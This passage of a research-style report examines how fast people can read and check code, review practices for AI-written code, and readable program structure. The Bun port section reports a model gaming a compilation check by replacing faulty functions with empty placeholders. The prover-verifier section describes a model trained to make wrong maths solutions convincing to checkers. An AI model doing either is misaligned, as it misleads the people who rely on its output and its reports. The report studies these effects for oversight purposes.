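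Xia and colleagues didn't record how many lines anyone read, so their results don't give a reading speed. The best evidence on reading speed comes from formal inspections.

### How fast inspectors read, and what they find

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM used. About four people, including the program's designer and coder, first study the material individually. Then they meet, and one of them talks through it while the others look for errors. They cover every piece of logic at least once and don't stop to discuss repairs.

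Fagan's planning rates for systems code, such as parts of an operating system, were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. Each inspector goes through the code twice, so the combined rate is about 68 lines an hour, though people often quote only the meeting rate. A 1,000-line program would take each person nearly 15 hours, or about 59 person-hours for a team of four, not counting the time to fix errors.

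Business software was much quicker to inspect. A team at the insurance company Aetna prepared at 709 statements an hour and inspected at 539, on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, or 82% of all the errors found. Tests of individual modules found the other eight per thousand, and no more turned up in the final tests or six months of use. The 82% overstates the share of errors caught by reading code, because it includes errors found in the design before the code existed, and the total leaves out any errors that were never found.

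Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for the developers' ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

| Evidence | Material | Lines or statements per hour | Result |
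|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, IBM | Systems code | 125 preparing, 150 in the meeting | 38% fewer errors in later testing than after informal walk-throughs |
| Fagan, Aetna | Business program | 709 preparing, 539 in the meeting | 82% of known errors, including those in the design |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Developers' own programs | 200 or less | More than half of defects |

These results are good for someone who wants to improve a program, but much less reassuring for someone who needs to rule out a behaviour. If a program has ten faults and a reader has an 82% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. With a 50% chance per fault, it falls to one in 1,024.

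### Where the 200-to-400-line limit comes from

Programmers often hear that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The figure comes from a study by Smart Bear, which sold the code-review software used in it. According to the company's account on the trade site CM Crossroads, 50 developers at Cisco used the software for ten months and carried out 2,500 reviews. They found sharply fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

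Nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so finding few defects per line could mean that the reviewer read badly or that there were few to find. Smart Bear used both interpretations. Reviewers also found very few defects in changes that their authors had annotated before the review, and after examining 300 of these reviews, the company concluded that the authors had already cleaned up their code. It describes no similar check on the large reviews. Large changes may well contain more routine code. At Google, changes of more than about 1,250 lines attract fewer comments on average, which Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, attribute to automatically generated code and large deletions.

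There is some independent support for a limit of roughly 400 lines. Fagan noticed that most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else, so he advised a maximum of two hours per session and two sessions a day. At 150 lines an hour, a team would cover 300 lines in one session. But in the same two hours it would cover more than 1,000 statements of Aetna's business program. Fatigue seems to limit reading time, and the number of lines read in that time depends on how difficult they are. Kemerer and Paulk's results support reading slowly, but they don't show that a reader who takes enough breaks has to stop at 400 lines.

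### Reviewing a change is easier than auditing a program

Most code reading at work is now change review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the main program. These changes are usually small. Sadowski and colleagues analysed nine million changes at Google and found a median size of 24 lines, with over 10% changing a single line. The median was 44 lines at the chip maker AMD, 263 at the telecoms company Lucent, and between 11 and 32 in open-source projects. Fewer than a quarter of Google's changes had more than one reviewer.

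Google's reviewers also have aims other than finding faults. One of the company's first employees said it introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. When the researchers asked 44 developers about a recent change of theirs, only two said the review comments had pointed out a bug. Approval by a colleague is weak evidence that someone has searched hard for faults, though the result doesn't show that the reviewers were careless, since many of the changes may have had no bugs.

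Reviewers can check code much faster when they already know the program. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 real changes. One approved or questioned code almost immediately because she had long checked every change to that project, but she said that something completely new could take her an hour. Several others said that reviews went faster when they had agreed on the solution with the author beforehand.

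Reviewers changed their methods as the code changes got bigger. They mostly read small changes straight through, the largest of which had 176 lines in six files. For larger ones, they dealt with the easy parts first, started from the core of the change, or divided it into chunks. Working in chunks was manageable, but reviewers lost the overview, and in two reviews the reviewer read the whole change again at the end to check that it was consistent. Some gave up on understanding a change fully. One, who had reviewed only part of a change, said it was "impossible to fit" into his or her head, and another said he relied on the automated tests for a really big change.

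The reviewers' speed can be estimated from the study's figures. Excluding one change that was largely a generated file, the other 24 came to about 11,500 added and removed lines. All the sessions together, including interviews, lasted less than 15 hours, so the reviewers got through more than 780 lines an hour. That is over five times the speed of Fagan's meetings on systems code. It is not a reading rate, because the reviewers didn't read all the code they judged.

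Someone auditing a whole unfamiliar program lacks most of these advantages. Levy and Feitelson interviewed developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding a piece of code. In the lending program with 40 functions, someone reviewing a change to one function has to consider how it might affect the other 39. An auditor who can't assume that anything works has to consider 780 pairs of functions, as well as combinations of three or more.

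People can check far more code by reading it one small change at a time than by auditing it all at once, as long as somebody understood the earlier versions. If a language model writes the whole program at once, there are no earlier versions, so the first reader has to audit all of it.

### What the readers of OpenSSL missed

A reviewer can miss a serious fault even in a change to a well-known program. OpenSSL is a free encryption library that a large part of the web relies on. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted a new feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the message back.

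The new code did not check the stated length against the data it received. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. One of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the code before accepting it. The fault, later named Heartbleed, went out to users in March 2012 and became public only in April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently.

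The code was open to everyone for more than two years, but that doesn't show how many people read it carefully. The fault was a missing line, which should have compared the stated length with the real one. Every line that was there did something sensible, so a reader checking each line could get to the end without seeing anything wrong. Fagan found the same pattern at Aetna, where about half of the errors that inspectors caught were logic errors, mostly omissions. His remedy was a checklist, and one of its questions was whether the program explicitly tests its input values. That question applies directly to the heartbeat code, but a reviewer still has to ask it about every input.

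An author who wants a fault to get past the reader makes reading less reliable than any of these studies suggest.

### A realistic reading rate

The estimate that reading a program as large as macOS would take 19 years without sleep assumed 600 lines an hour, which is faster than either of the teams Fagan describes went in its meetings. At 150 lines an hour, it would take 76 years. At the same rate, each of the 80-line programs that Kumar and colleagues obtained for extracting a clinical value would take about half an hour.

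The inspection studies support a rate of about 150 to 200 lines an hour for one careful pass through important code, for no more than about four hours a day. Rates range from about 70 lines an hour for systems code that each person goes through twice to about 540 for straightforward business code.

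## Is code written by language models still being read and understood?

At the company with the most detailed records, people still look at most of the code written by language models but comment on a much smaller share of it than they used to. Experiments suggest that programmers understand code less well when a model writes it for them than when they write it themselves, but these experiments don't show that model-written code is harder to read than human-written code of the same length.

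### Review records

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are accepted into the main program). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

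| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing grew by only half. By a rough calculation from these figures, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, slightly more per person, but the number that got no human review grew about ninefold.

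Reviewers also did not give machine-written code less attention than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and after the mandate they got about 9% more comments. The volume of code seems to have reduced review of all code, whether or not AI wrote it.

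Public repositories give a less consistent picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to 40%.

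Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In mid-2025, over half of merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by humans.

However, this kind of comparison depends on how one classifies a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who looked at the change.

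The people approving code may also know little about it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little or no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Automated reviews replace only part of what human reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the comments from AI agents suggested improvements or pointed out defects. People also asked questions to understand a change, discussed tests and passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents.

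People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code, so they didn't simply approve the agent-written code they discussed. But only 2.3% of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The study identified authors by their accounts, so code that a developer generated with a model and submitted under their own name counted as human-written.

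### What developers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Some respondents compared their recent reviews with those from before AI-assisted coding:

| Experience as a reviewer | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
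| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |
| I lacked the author's reasoning, which I needed | 31% | 33% |

Descriptions of code changes have improved, perhaps because language models now write many of them, but authors have become less able to explain their changes. When one interviewee asked an author about a choice in the code, the author replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that." A fluent description is little help to a reviewer who wants to know the author's reasons for a solution if the author didn't choose it.

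Most respondents (71%, against 14% who disagreed) said their reviews now focus more on design and intent. This may be because software catches the small mistakes, which would be a sensible division of labour, or because people no longer have time for the details. The interviews support both explanations. Respondents were split on whether code review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. These percentages are a rough guide, because only 9% of the people invited took part and they had to remember how they used to work.

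The worry behind these answers is what developers call "comprehension debt", which builds up when generated code enters a system faster than they can understand and review it. The team saves time at first but loses time later, when someone has to repair code that nobody can explain. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, based on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of another 80.

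Some of these builders propose keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the code whenever they need it, an approach Lyu and colleagues call "regenerative software". Nobody would have to understand the code for long, but someone would still have to judge whether the specifications and tests were good enough.

Agarwal and colleagues also used a language model to label 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, and built a causal theory from the labels. They conclude that AI can strengthen or weaken review, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. The posts and threads contain arguments and anecdotes, so the theory is a set of hypotheses to test, not a measurement of how much understanding teams have lost.

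### Experiments on understanding

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested understanding directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one small Java program alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find the faults.

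| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the assistant | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| False alarms | 3 of 127 marks | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

Using the assistant cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults. For a program this small, the time saved easily justifies the slower search. But participants did the search in the same session, and they said they found 59% of the faults in their own code, and 34% of those in the assisted code, by remembering the original. After a year, they might have forgotten both programs and do about as badly with either as with code they had never seen.

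Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Ten people admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one said that once the tests passed, any remaining trouble was "a problem for my future self."

Other experiments on delegation have had mixed results:

- In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 developers, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, those who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI assistance did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had delegated the coding.
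- *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had 54 people build a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only high-level help. The agent's users understood their own code less well. Novices who used the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less.
- In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), the coding assistant GitHub Copilot helped people extend an existing program but didn't improve their understanding of it. One participant's code passed all 13 tests, but the participant scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.
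- Alakmeh and colleagues, also in Oertel's summary, found no major difference in comprehension among 21 participants with and without AI.

*(Im)Paired Programming* also shows why success at a later task can be a misleading sign of understanding. The agent's users were better at extending their programs without help, but this was because their programs had been more accurate to begin with. Once the researchers accounted for that initial accuracy, the agent's users did worse.

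These experiments compare ways of producing code and don't test whether machine-written code is harder for a stranger to read. Oertel's "never seen" column doesn't measure that either, because a language model had written two of the three ready-made solutions. One participant, unaware that a model had written the unseen program, cited it as an example of how much easier human-written code is to understand.

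*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners understood generated code in only 32.5% of 160 tasks. Half of the programs contained bugs, and there was no comparison with human-written code, so the result may mainly show that beginners find code difficult. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues. Developers took over code that others had written with AI, and the experiment found no sign that it was harder to maintain.

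### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, was rewritten much faster than anyone could read the new code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising its translation from the programming language Zig into Rust. He was the only engineer on the project, and for much of it he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source.

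The Zig original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. If someone read 400 lines an hour, at least twice the rate that inspection studies support for important code, reading that many lines once would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, while the port took 11 days. The Rust version is longer, at about 780,000 lines by July, and would take 1,950 hours, or nearly 49 weeks. At its peak, the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of output would take more than three hours to read.

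Sumner says he read "a lot of the code" himself, side by side with the original. For the rest, he relied on other checks:

- **Tests:** Bun's existing tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could run on the new version. They make more than a million individual checks, and Sumner merged the port only once the whole suite passed on every platform.
- **AI reviewers:** Two separate instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong.
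- **The compiler:** Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's allows. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where some of these protections don't apply.
- **Checks after the merge:** The team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail.

Sumner also watched the process and corrected the instructions when it went wrong. For example, when asked to make the code compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. He fixed this by changing the reviewers' instructions rather than repairing each function by hand.

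The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. One of these bugs came from a line that added a file to a list while checking that a condition was true. Zig always runs that code. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved the translation.

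Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust code, because the translation follows the original closely. That is plausible, but it means the team's understanding came from years of work on the earlier version. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. A lender that asks a language model for an entirely new program may have no such engineer or tests.

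### What stable revert rates can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review was letting more faults through. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also fits with the evidence from Google that review comments rarely pointed out bugs even before coding agents. If human comments caught few bugs, a company could lose many of those comments without seeing more reverts.

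Revert rates are much weaker evidence about understanding. Someone has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before they can revert that change, so a team that reads less of its code might also revert less. Any check limited to the two weeks after a change would have missed OpenSSL's Heartbleed fault. A team can also fix a fault without understanding the code, by asking the language model for another change and rerunning the tests.

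## Can naming and structure keep a large artifact readable?

Programmers usually divide a program that is too long to read into named parts, so that a reader has to keep only a few in mind at once. This helps a great deal with tracing how the program handles a particular case or changing one part of it. It helps less with checking that the program never does a particular thing, unless something besides the names guarantees what each part can do.

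### What has to be true of the parts

Suppose each of the 40 functions in the lending program has 25 lines, a two-line description, and calls to at most five other functions. To understand one function, a reader needs its 25 lines of code and at most 10 lines of description. That maximum of 35 lines stays the same if the program grows to 4,000 functions and 100,000 lines. A part's interface is its description and the permitted ways of using it. A reader has to know less about what is behind an interface when the interface is narrower.

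For this to work, every description has to be accurate. Even if 99% of them are, a program with 4,000 functions has 40 misleading descriptions, and a reader can't tell which ones they are without reading the code.

Each part must also affect the others only in the ways its description states. A function called `format_address` might return a correctly formatted address and also mark the applicant as an existing customer. If its description mentions only the address, someone reading the other 39 functions has no reason to look inside it for a change to the applicant's status.

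When both conditions hold, structure can even help rule out a behaviour. Suppose the programming language allows only one function to record an approval, and that function first refuses anyone with a past default and no collateral. A reader then needs to check only that function and the code that supplies those two facts. But the language has to enforce the restriction. If it were just a convention that programmers usually follow, the reader would have to check the other 39 functions too.

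### What an extra concept saves

Some of the best experiments on structure come from inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns rules about how things are related. Here is a program for "X is a grandparent of Y":

```
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
```

A learning system can shorten the program by inventing an intermediate concept, `p1`, which means "parent":

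```
p(X,Y)  if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
```

The saving grows quickly. For an ancestor k generations back, the first style needs 2ᵏ rules with k conditions each, while the second always needs three rules with k + 2 conditions in total. At ten generations, that is 10,240 conditions compared with 12.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested whether such concepts help people. They gave four programs about family relations to 78 cognitive science students who had some training in the logic language Prolog, and asked seven questions about each program. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw the meaningless labels `q1` and `q2`. Each student had the extra concept in two of the four programs. The average scores below combine all versions and come from the published group averages.

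| Program | Without `p1` | With `p1` | Average score out of 7 | Students who named the relation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 rules, 4 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 4 rules, 8 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 rules, 24 conditions | 3 rules, 5 conditions | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 4 rules, 6 conditions | 4 rules, 5 conditions | 4.2 | 32 |

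Familiar words made the programs easier to understand. The extra concept did not help in general. It may have helped with the great-grandparent program, where it saved the most text, but only when the words were meaningless and students answered the questions before trying to name the relation. That gain was about 1.6 points and only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

However, the concept was always called `p1` rather than "parent", so the experiment tested structure without a good name. Students who worked out what a program meant did much better. On the ancestor program, those who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75, and those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. Understanding may have led to the name rather than the reverse, and asking students to think of a name first didn't improve their answers. Still, some students in a pilot study wrote meaningful names beside the program unprompted,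 presumably because it made the questions easier.

The ancestor program was the hardest, although it was shorter than the great-grandparent program. It is recursive, meaning that it uses "ancestor" in its own definition: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. A reader can't finish understanding the parts before moving on to the whole. (The ancestor program also came last, so some students may have been tired.)

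These results fit those of Lage and colleagues, who found that readers were slower when recurring concepts had names. A name saves time if the reader already knows what it means or sees it often enough to learn it.

### Learning from a machine's rules

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals. They wanted to meet the standard for "ultra-strong" machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988, which requires the machine to teach people what it has learned so that they do better than people who only studied the same examples.

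Of 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the four rules that a system called Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21 who saw the rules without first looking for them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

So people can use a relation they couldn't have discovered themselves. But students trained in logic scored only 4.33 out of 7 (62%) with just four rules to read. That would worry a reviewer who needs every answer to be right.

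### The cognitive window

Machine-generated rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. If the difference is negative, the explanation is harmful.

They tested this on a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A learning system produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves, using the concept of a "pair", meaning two marks in a line whose third space is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none.

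The main comparison had 58 people recruited online, half of whom saw explanations based on these rules. The explanations made no difference on positions that could be won in one move. On positions that took two moves to win, people who saw explanations did better than those who didn't (p = 0.028). On positions that took three, their performance fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which limits both a program's size and the work of applying it. The idea comes from Michie. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), he thought that programs had to balance storage against computation for humans to understand them.

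The limit on size treats a learner as someone searching through possible programs:

1. A rule has one conclusion and at most j conditions, so it has up to 1 + j places to fill.
2. With p concepts available for each place, there are p^(1+j) ways to fill them.
3. If the rule can follow any of m templates, there are m × p^(1+j) possible rules.
4. A program of n rules therefore has (m × p^(1+j))ⁿ possible versions, which is the same as mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

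The game had four templates, two concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per rule. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. There are 1,024 possible programs of two rules, about a million of four rules, and about 34 billion of seven rules.

Ai and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies in writing, and used how much of the learned program these descriptions covered to estimate the largest number of rules people could manage. The estimate was two rules for the online participants and four for a small group of students. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out, and none of the 86 written answers about it was of high quality.

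The second limit concerns mental work, which Ai and colleagues measure by adding up the symbols in everything a program evaluates while answering a question. A board with nine squares counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Asking for a possible move takes 12 symbols, which cover the board, the unknown next position and the word "move". The answer contains two boards and takes 21, and confirming success takes 1, so the question, answer and confirmation total 34.

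They compare this total with the total for a solution that uses as few concepts as possible, here only legal moves and wins. If the explained strategy's total isn't lower, they predict no benefit. For a win in one move, the two strategies are the same, so there is no benefit. For a win in two moves, the player can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies, which takes less work.

The window is a useful hypothesis, but this is weak evidence for a limit of two or four rules. The researchers estimated the limit from the same experiments they used to test it, and only one of the three strategies exceeded it. That strategy also required players to think further ahead, so its length may not have caused the harm. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The calculation also applies to learning a strategy and then playing without seeing it,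 whereas a code reviewer can keep the program on the screen.

Applying such limits to each part of a larger program might keep it readable while letting the whole program grow. An older system that learned chess endgame strategies limited each concept's definition to 7 ± 2 rules, based on an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. Ai and colleagues likewise suggest teaching a complicated strategy in small pieces.

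### What happened to large rule bases

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies and universities built expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as if/then rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one of the best known, XCON, to work out which components a customer's order needed and how they fitted together.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987, after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Someone who read the rules for four hours a day, spending five minutes on each, would need 129 working days to read them all, and about 1,550 rules would have changed by the time they finished.

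XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. A company that watched only XCON's results would have missed the problem, just as stable revert rates can hide a loss of understanding.

The way such systems run explains much of the difficulty. Rules don't call one another by name. The system compares them all with a shared store of facts, which is in effect each rule's interface. Any rule that matches may act and change the store, which can trigger other rules. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* examined systems with very large numbers of learned rules, 113,938 in one case, and found that a change to the store affected more rules as the total grew. The paper was about computing speed, but a person trying to predict the effects of a change also has more rules to consider as the total grows.

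Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, also say that the job a rule performs is usually not well specified, which makes the rule hard to understand and modify. They propose stating what a rule does separately from how it does it.

Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language and programming method that gave the rules more structure. The product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and dividing the rules into modules let maintainers specialise. If modules affected one another only through their interfaces, dividing 6,200 rules into 62 modules of 100 would reduce the pairs of rules that might interact from about 19 million to about 307,000, plus 1,891 pairs of modules. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so they couldn't test how well the structure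 survived years of further changes.

### Rules without reasons

A rule can be clear and properly labelled and still leave out what a reader most needs to know. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford, used several hundred rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. William Clancey, who tried to use the rules for teaching, argued in 1983 that they left out the reasoning behind them. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but didn't mention that the drug can permanently discolour developing teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when a life-threatening infection justifies an exception.

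Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions could carry hidden meaning. One rule checked that a patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguished this common-sense check from the medical conditions. Muggleton and colleagues summarise Clancey as arguing that a uniform set of if/then rules causes trouble when people other than the original author modify it or when teachers use it. Anyone who modifies a generated rule set they inherited has the first problem, and may have no original author to ask.

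### Learned libraries and restricted code

Newer systems build their own libraries of reusable functions. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, solves a collection of programming tasks, finds pieces that recur in its solutions, and turns some of them into functions. Roughly, it adds a function if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten to use it. It can then build new functions from old ones. For example, it learned to sort a list by repeatedly finding the next largest number, using a function it had built from simpler ones.

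The shortest library isn't necessarily the easiest to read. Writing out a 12-symbol piece twice takes 24 symbols. Defining it once and using a one-symbol name takes about 15, so compression favours the new function. But the named concepts that slowed Lage's readers also appeared only twice. People building a library for human readers should probably require more than two uses before adding a function, or favour concepts that readers already know.

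DreamCoder's functions also have no meaningful names. LILO, published by Gabriel Grand and colleagues in 2023, has a language model write a name and a short description for each function. This documentation helped the language model use the library to solve further tasks, but that doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate enough for a human reviewer to rely on.

Coding rules can make it easier to check the second condition, that parts interact only as stated. In 2006, Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for safety-critical code in the language C. They forbid recursion, which gave Muggleton's students the most trouble, and require every loop to have a fixed upper limit. No function should be longer than about 60 lines. The rules also ban function pointers, which let a program choose which function to call while it is running. Without them, a reader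 can always see which function comes next.

Software can check most of these rules and reject generated code that breaks them, but these checks can't verify that a function named `overdue_balance` returns the overdue balance. The restrictions can also make a program longer, for example when a few recursive lines have to become a loop that tracks its own position.

### Training models to be checkable

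Developers can also train a language model to write text that is easier for people to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with solutions to primary-school maths problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check.

They then trained a "prover" model and a smaller "verifier" model that judged its solutions. In some rounds the prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others it had to write wrong ones that the verifier would accept. As training went on, people working under time limits became better at judging solutions from the first kind of round, even though the training didn't use their judgments. The prover's accuracy improved less than it did when the model was trained only for correct answers.

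People also became worse at judging the deliberately wrong solutions. A model that learns what makes a solution convincing can also make a wrong one convincing, so a reviewer has to know which goal the model was pursuing. The solutions were only a few lines long, and people could check each one without reading the others, which is rarely possible with the functions in a large program.

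## How small can a model be and still match a black box on tabular data?

Tabular data has one row per case and one column per input, like a lender's records of past applicants. A decision tree with fewer than ten leaves predicts about as well as an ensemble of a hundred trees on some datasets, but on others every readable model predicts much worse. Noisy outcomes, small samples and a few dominant columns seem to help small models match larger ones, but researchers cannot reliably tell in advance how large the gap in accuracy will be.

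### The best tree and its size limit

Most software grows decision trees greedily, picking the question that best separates the cases and then repeating this in each branch. This is fast, but it can miss a question that separates the cases poorly alone but well when combined with the next one. If a small greedy tree is less accurate than a black box, a more accurate tree of the same size may therefore exist.

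Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the tree with the lowest value of the size-penalised error introduced earlier,

R = error rate + λ × number of leaves

and proves that no other tree does better. The proof covers only the training data, so another tree may still do better on new cases.

The penalty λ also limits how large the best tree can be:

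1. A tree with one leaf gives everyone the same answer. If its error rate is b, its R is b + λ.
2. Suppose the best tree has H leaves and error rate e. Its R can't be higher than that of the one-leaf tree, so e + λH ≤ b + λ.
3. Rearranging gives H ≤ 1 + (b − e)/λ.
4. Since e can't be below zero, H ≤ 1 + b/λ.

With two possible answers, b is at most 0.5, because the single leaf can give the more common answer. A λ of 0.01 therefore allows at most 51 leaves. If noise keeps every tree's error at 30% or more, the limit from step 3 falls to 21 leaves.

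The limit follows from the lender's choice of λ and doesn't guarantee that a tree of that size is accurate or readable. With λ at 0.001, the limit rises to 501 leaves, while the largest tree in Piltaver's experiments with readers had 11.

### How the search rules out trees

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, so GOSDT has to discard most trees without building them. It has several ways to do this:

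- **Hopeless beginnings:** Suppose the best tree so far has an R of 0.35. A half-built tree has four leaves, and the finished ones already misclassify 32% of all cases. Even if the other leaves make no mistakes, its R will be at least 0.32 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.36. GOSDT drops it, along with every tree that could grow from it.
- **Leaves not worth splitting:** If a leaf's mistakes amount to less than λ of all cases, correcting every one of them wouldn't pay for another leaf.
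- **Unavoidable mistakes:** If two applicants have identical records but only one repaid, no tree can be right about both. GOSDT counts such mistakes against unfinished branches.
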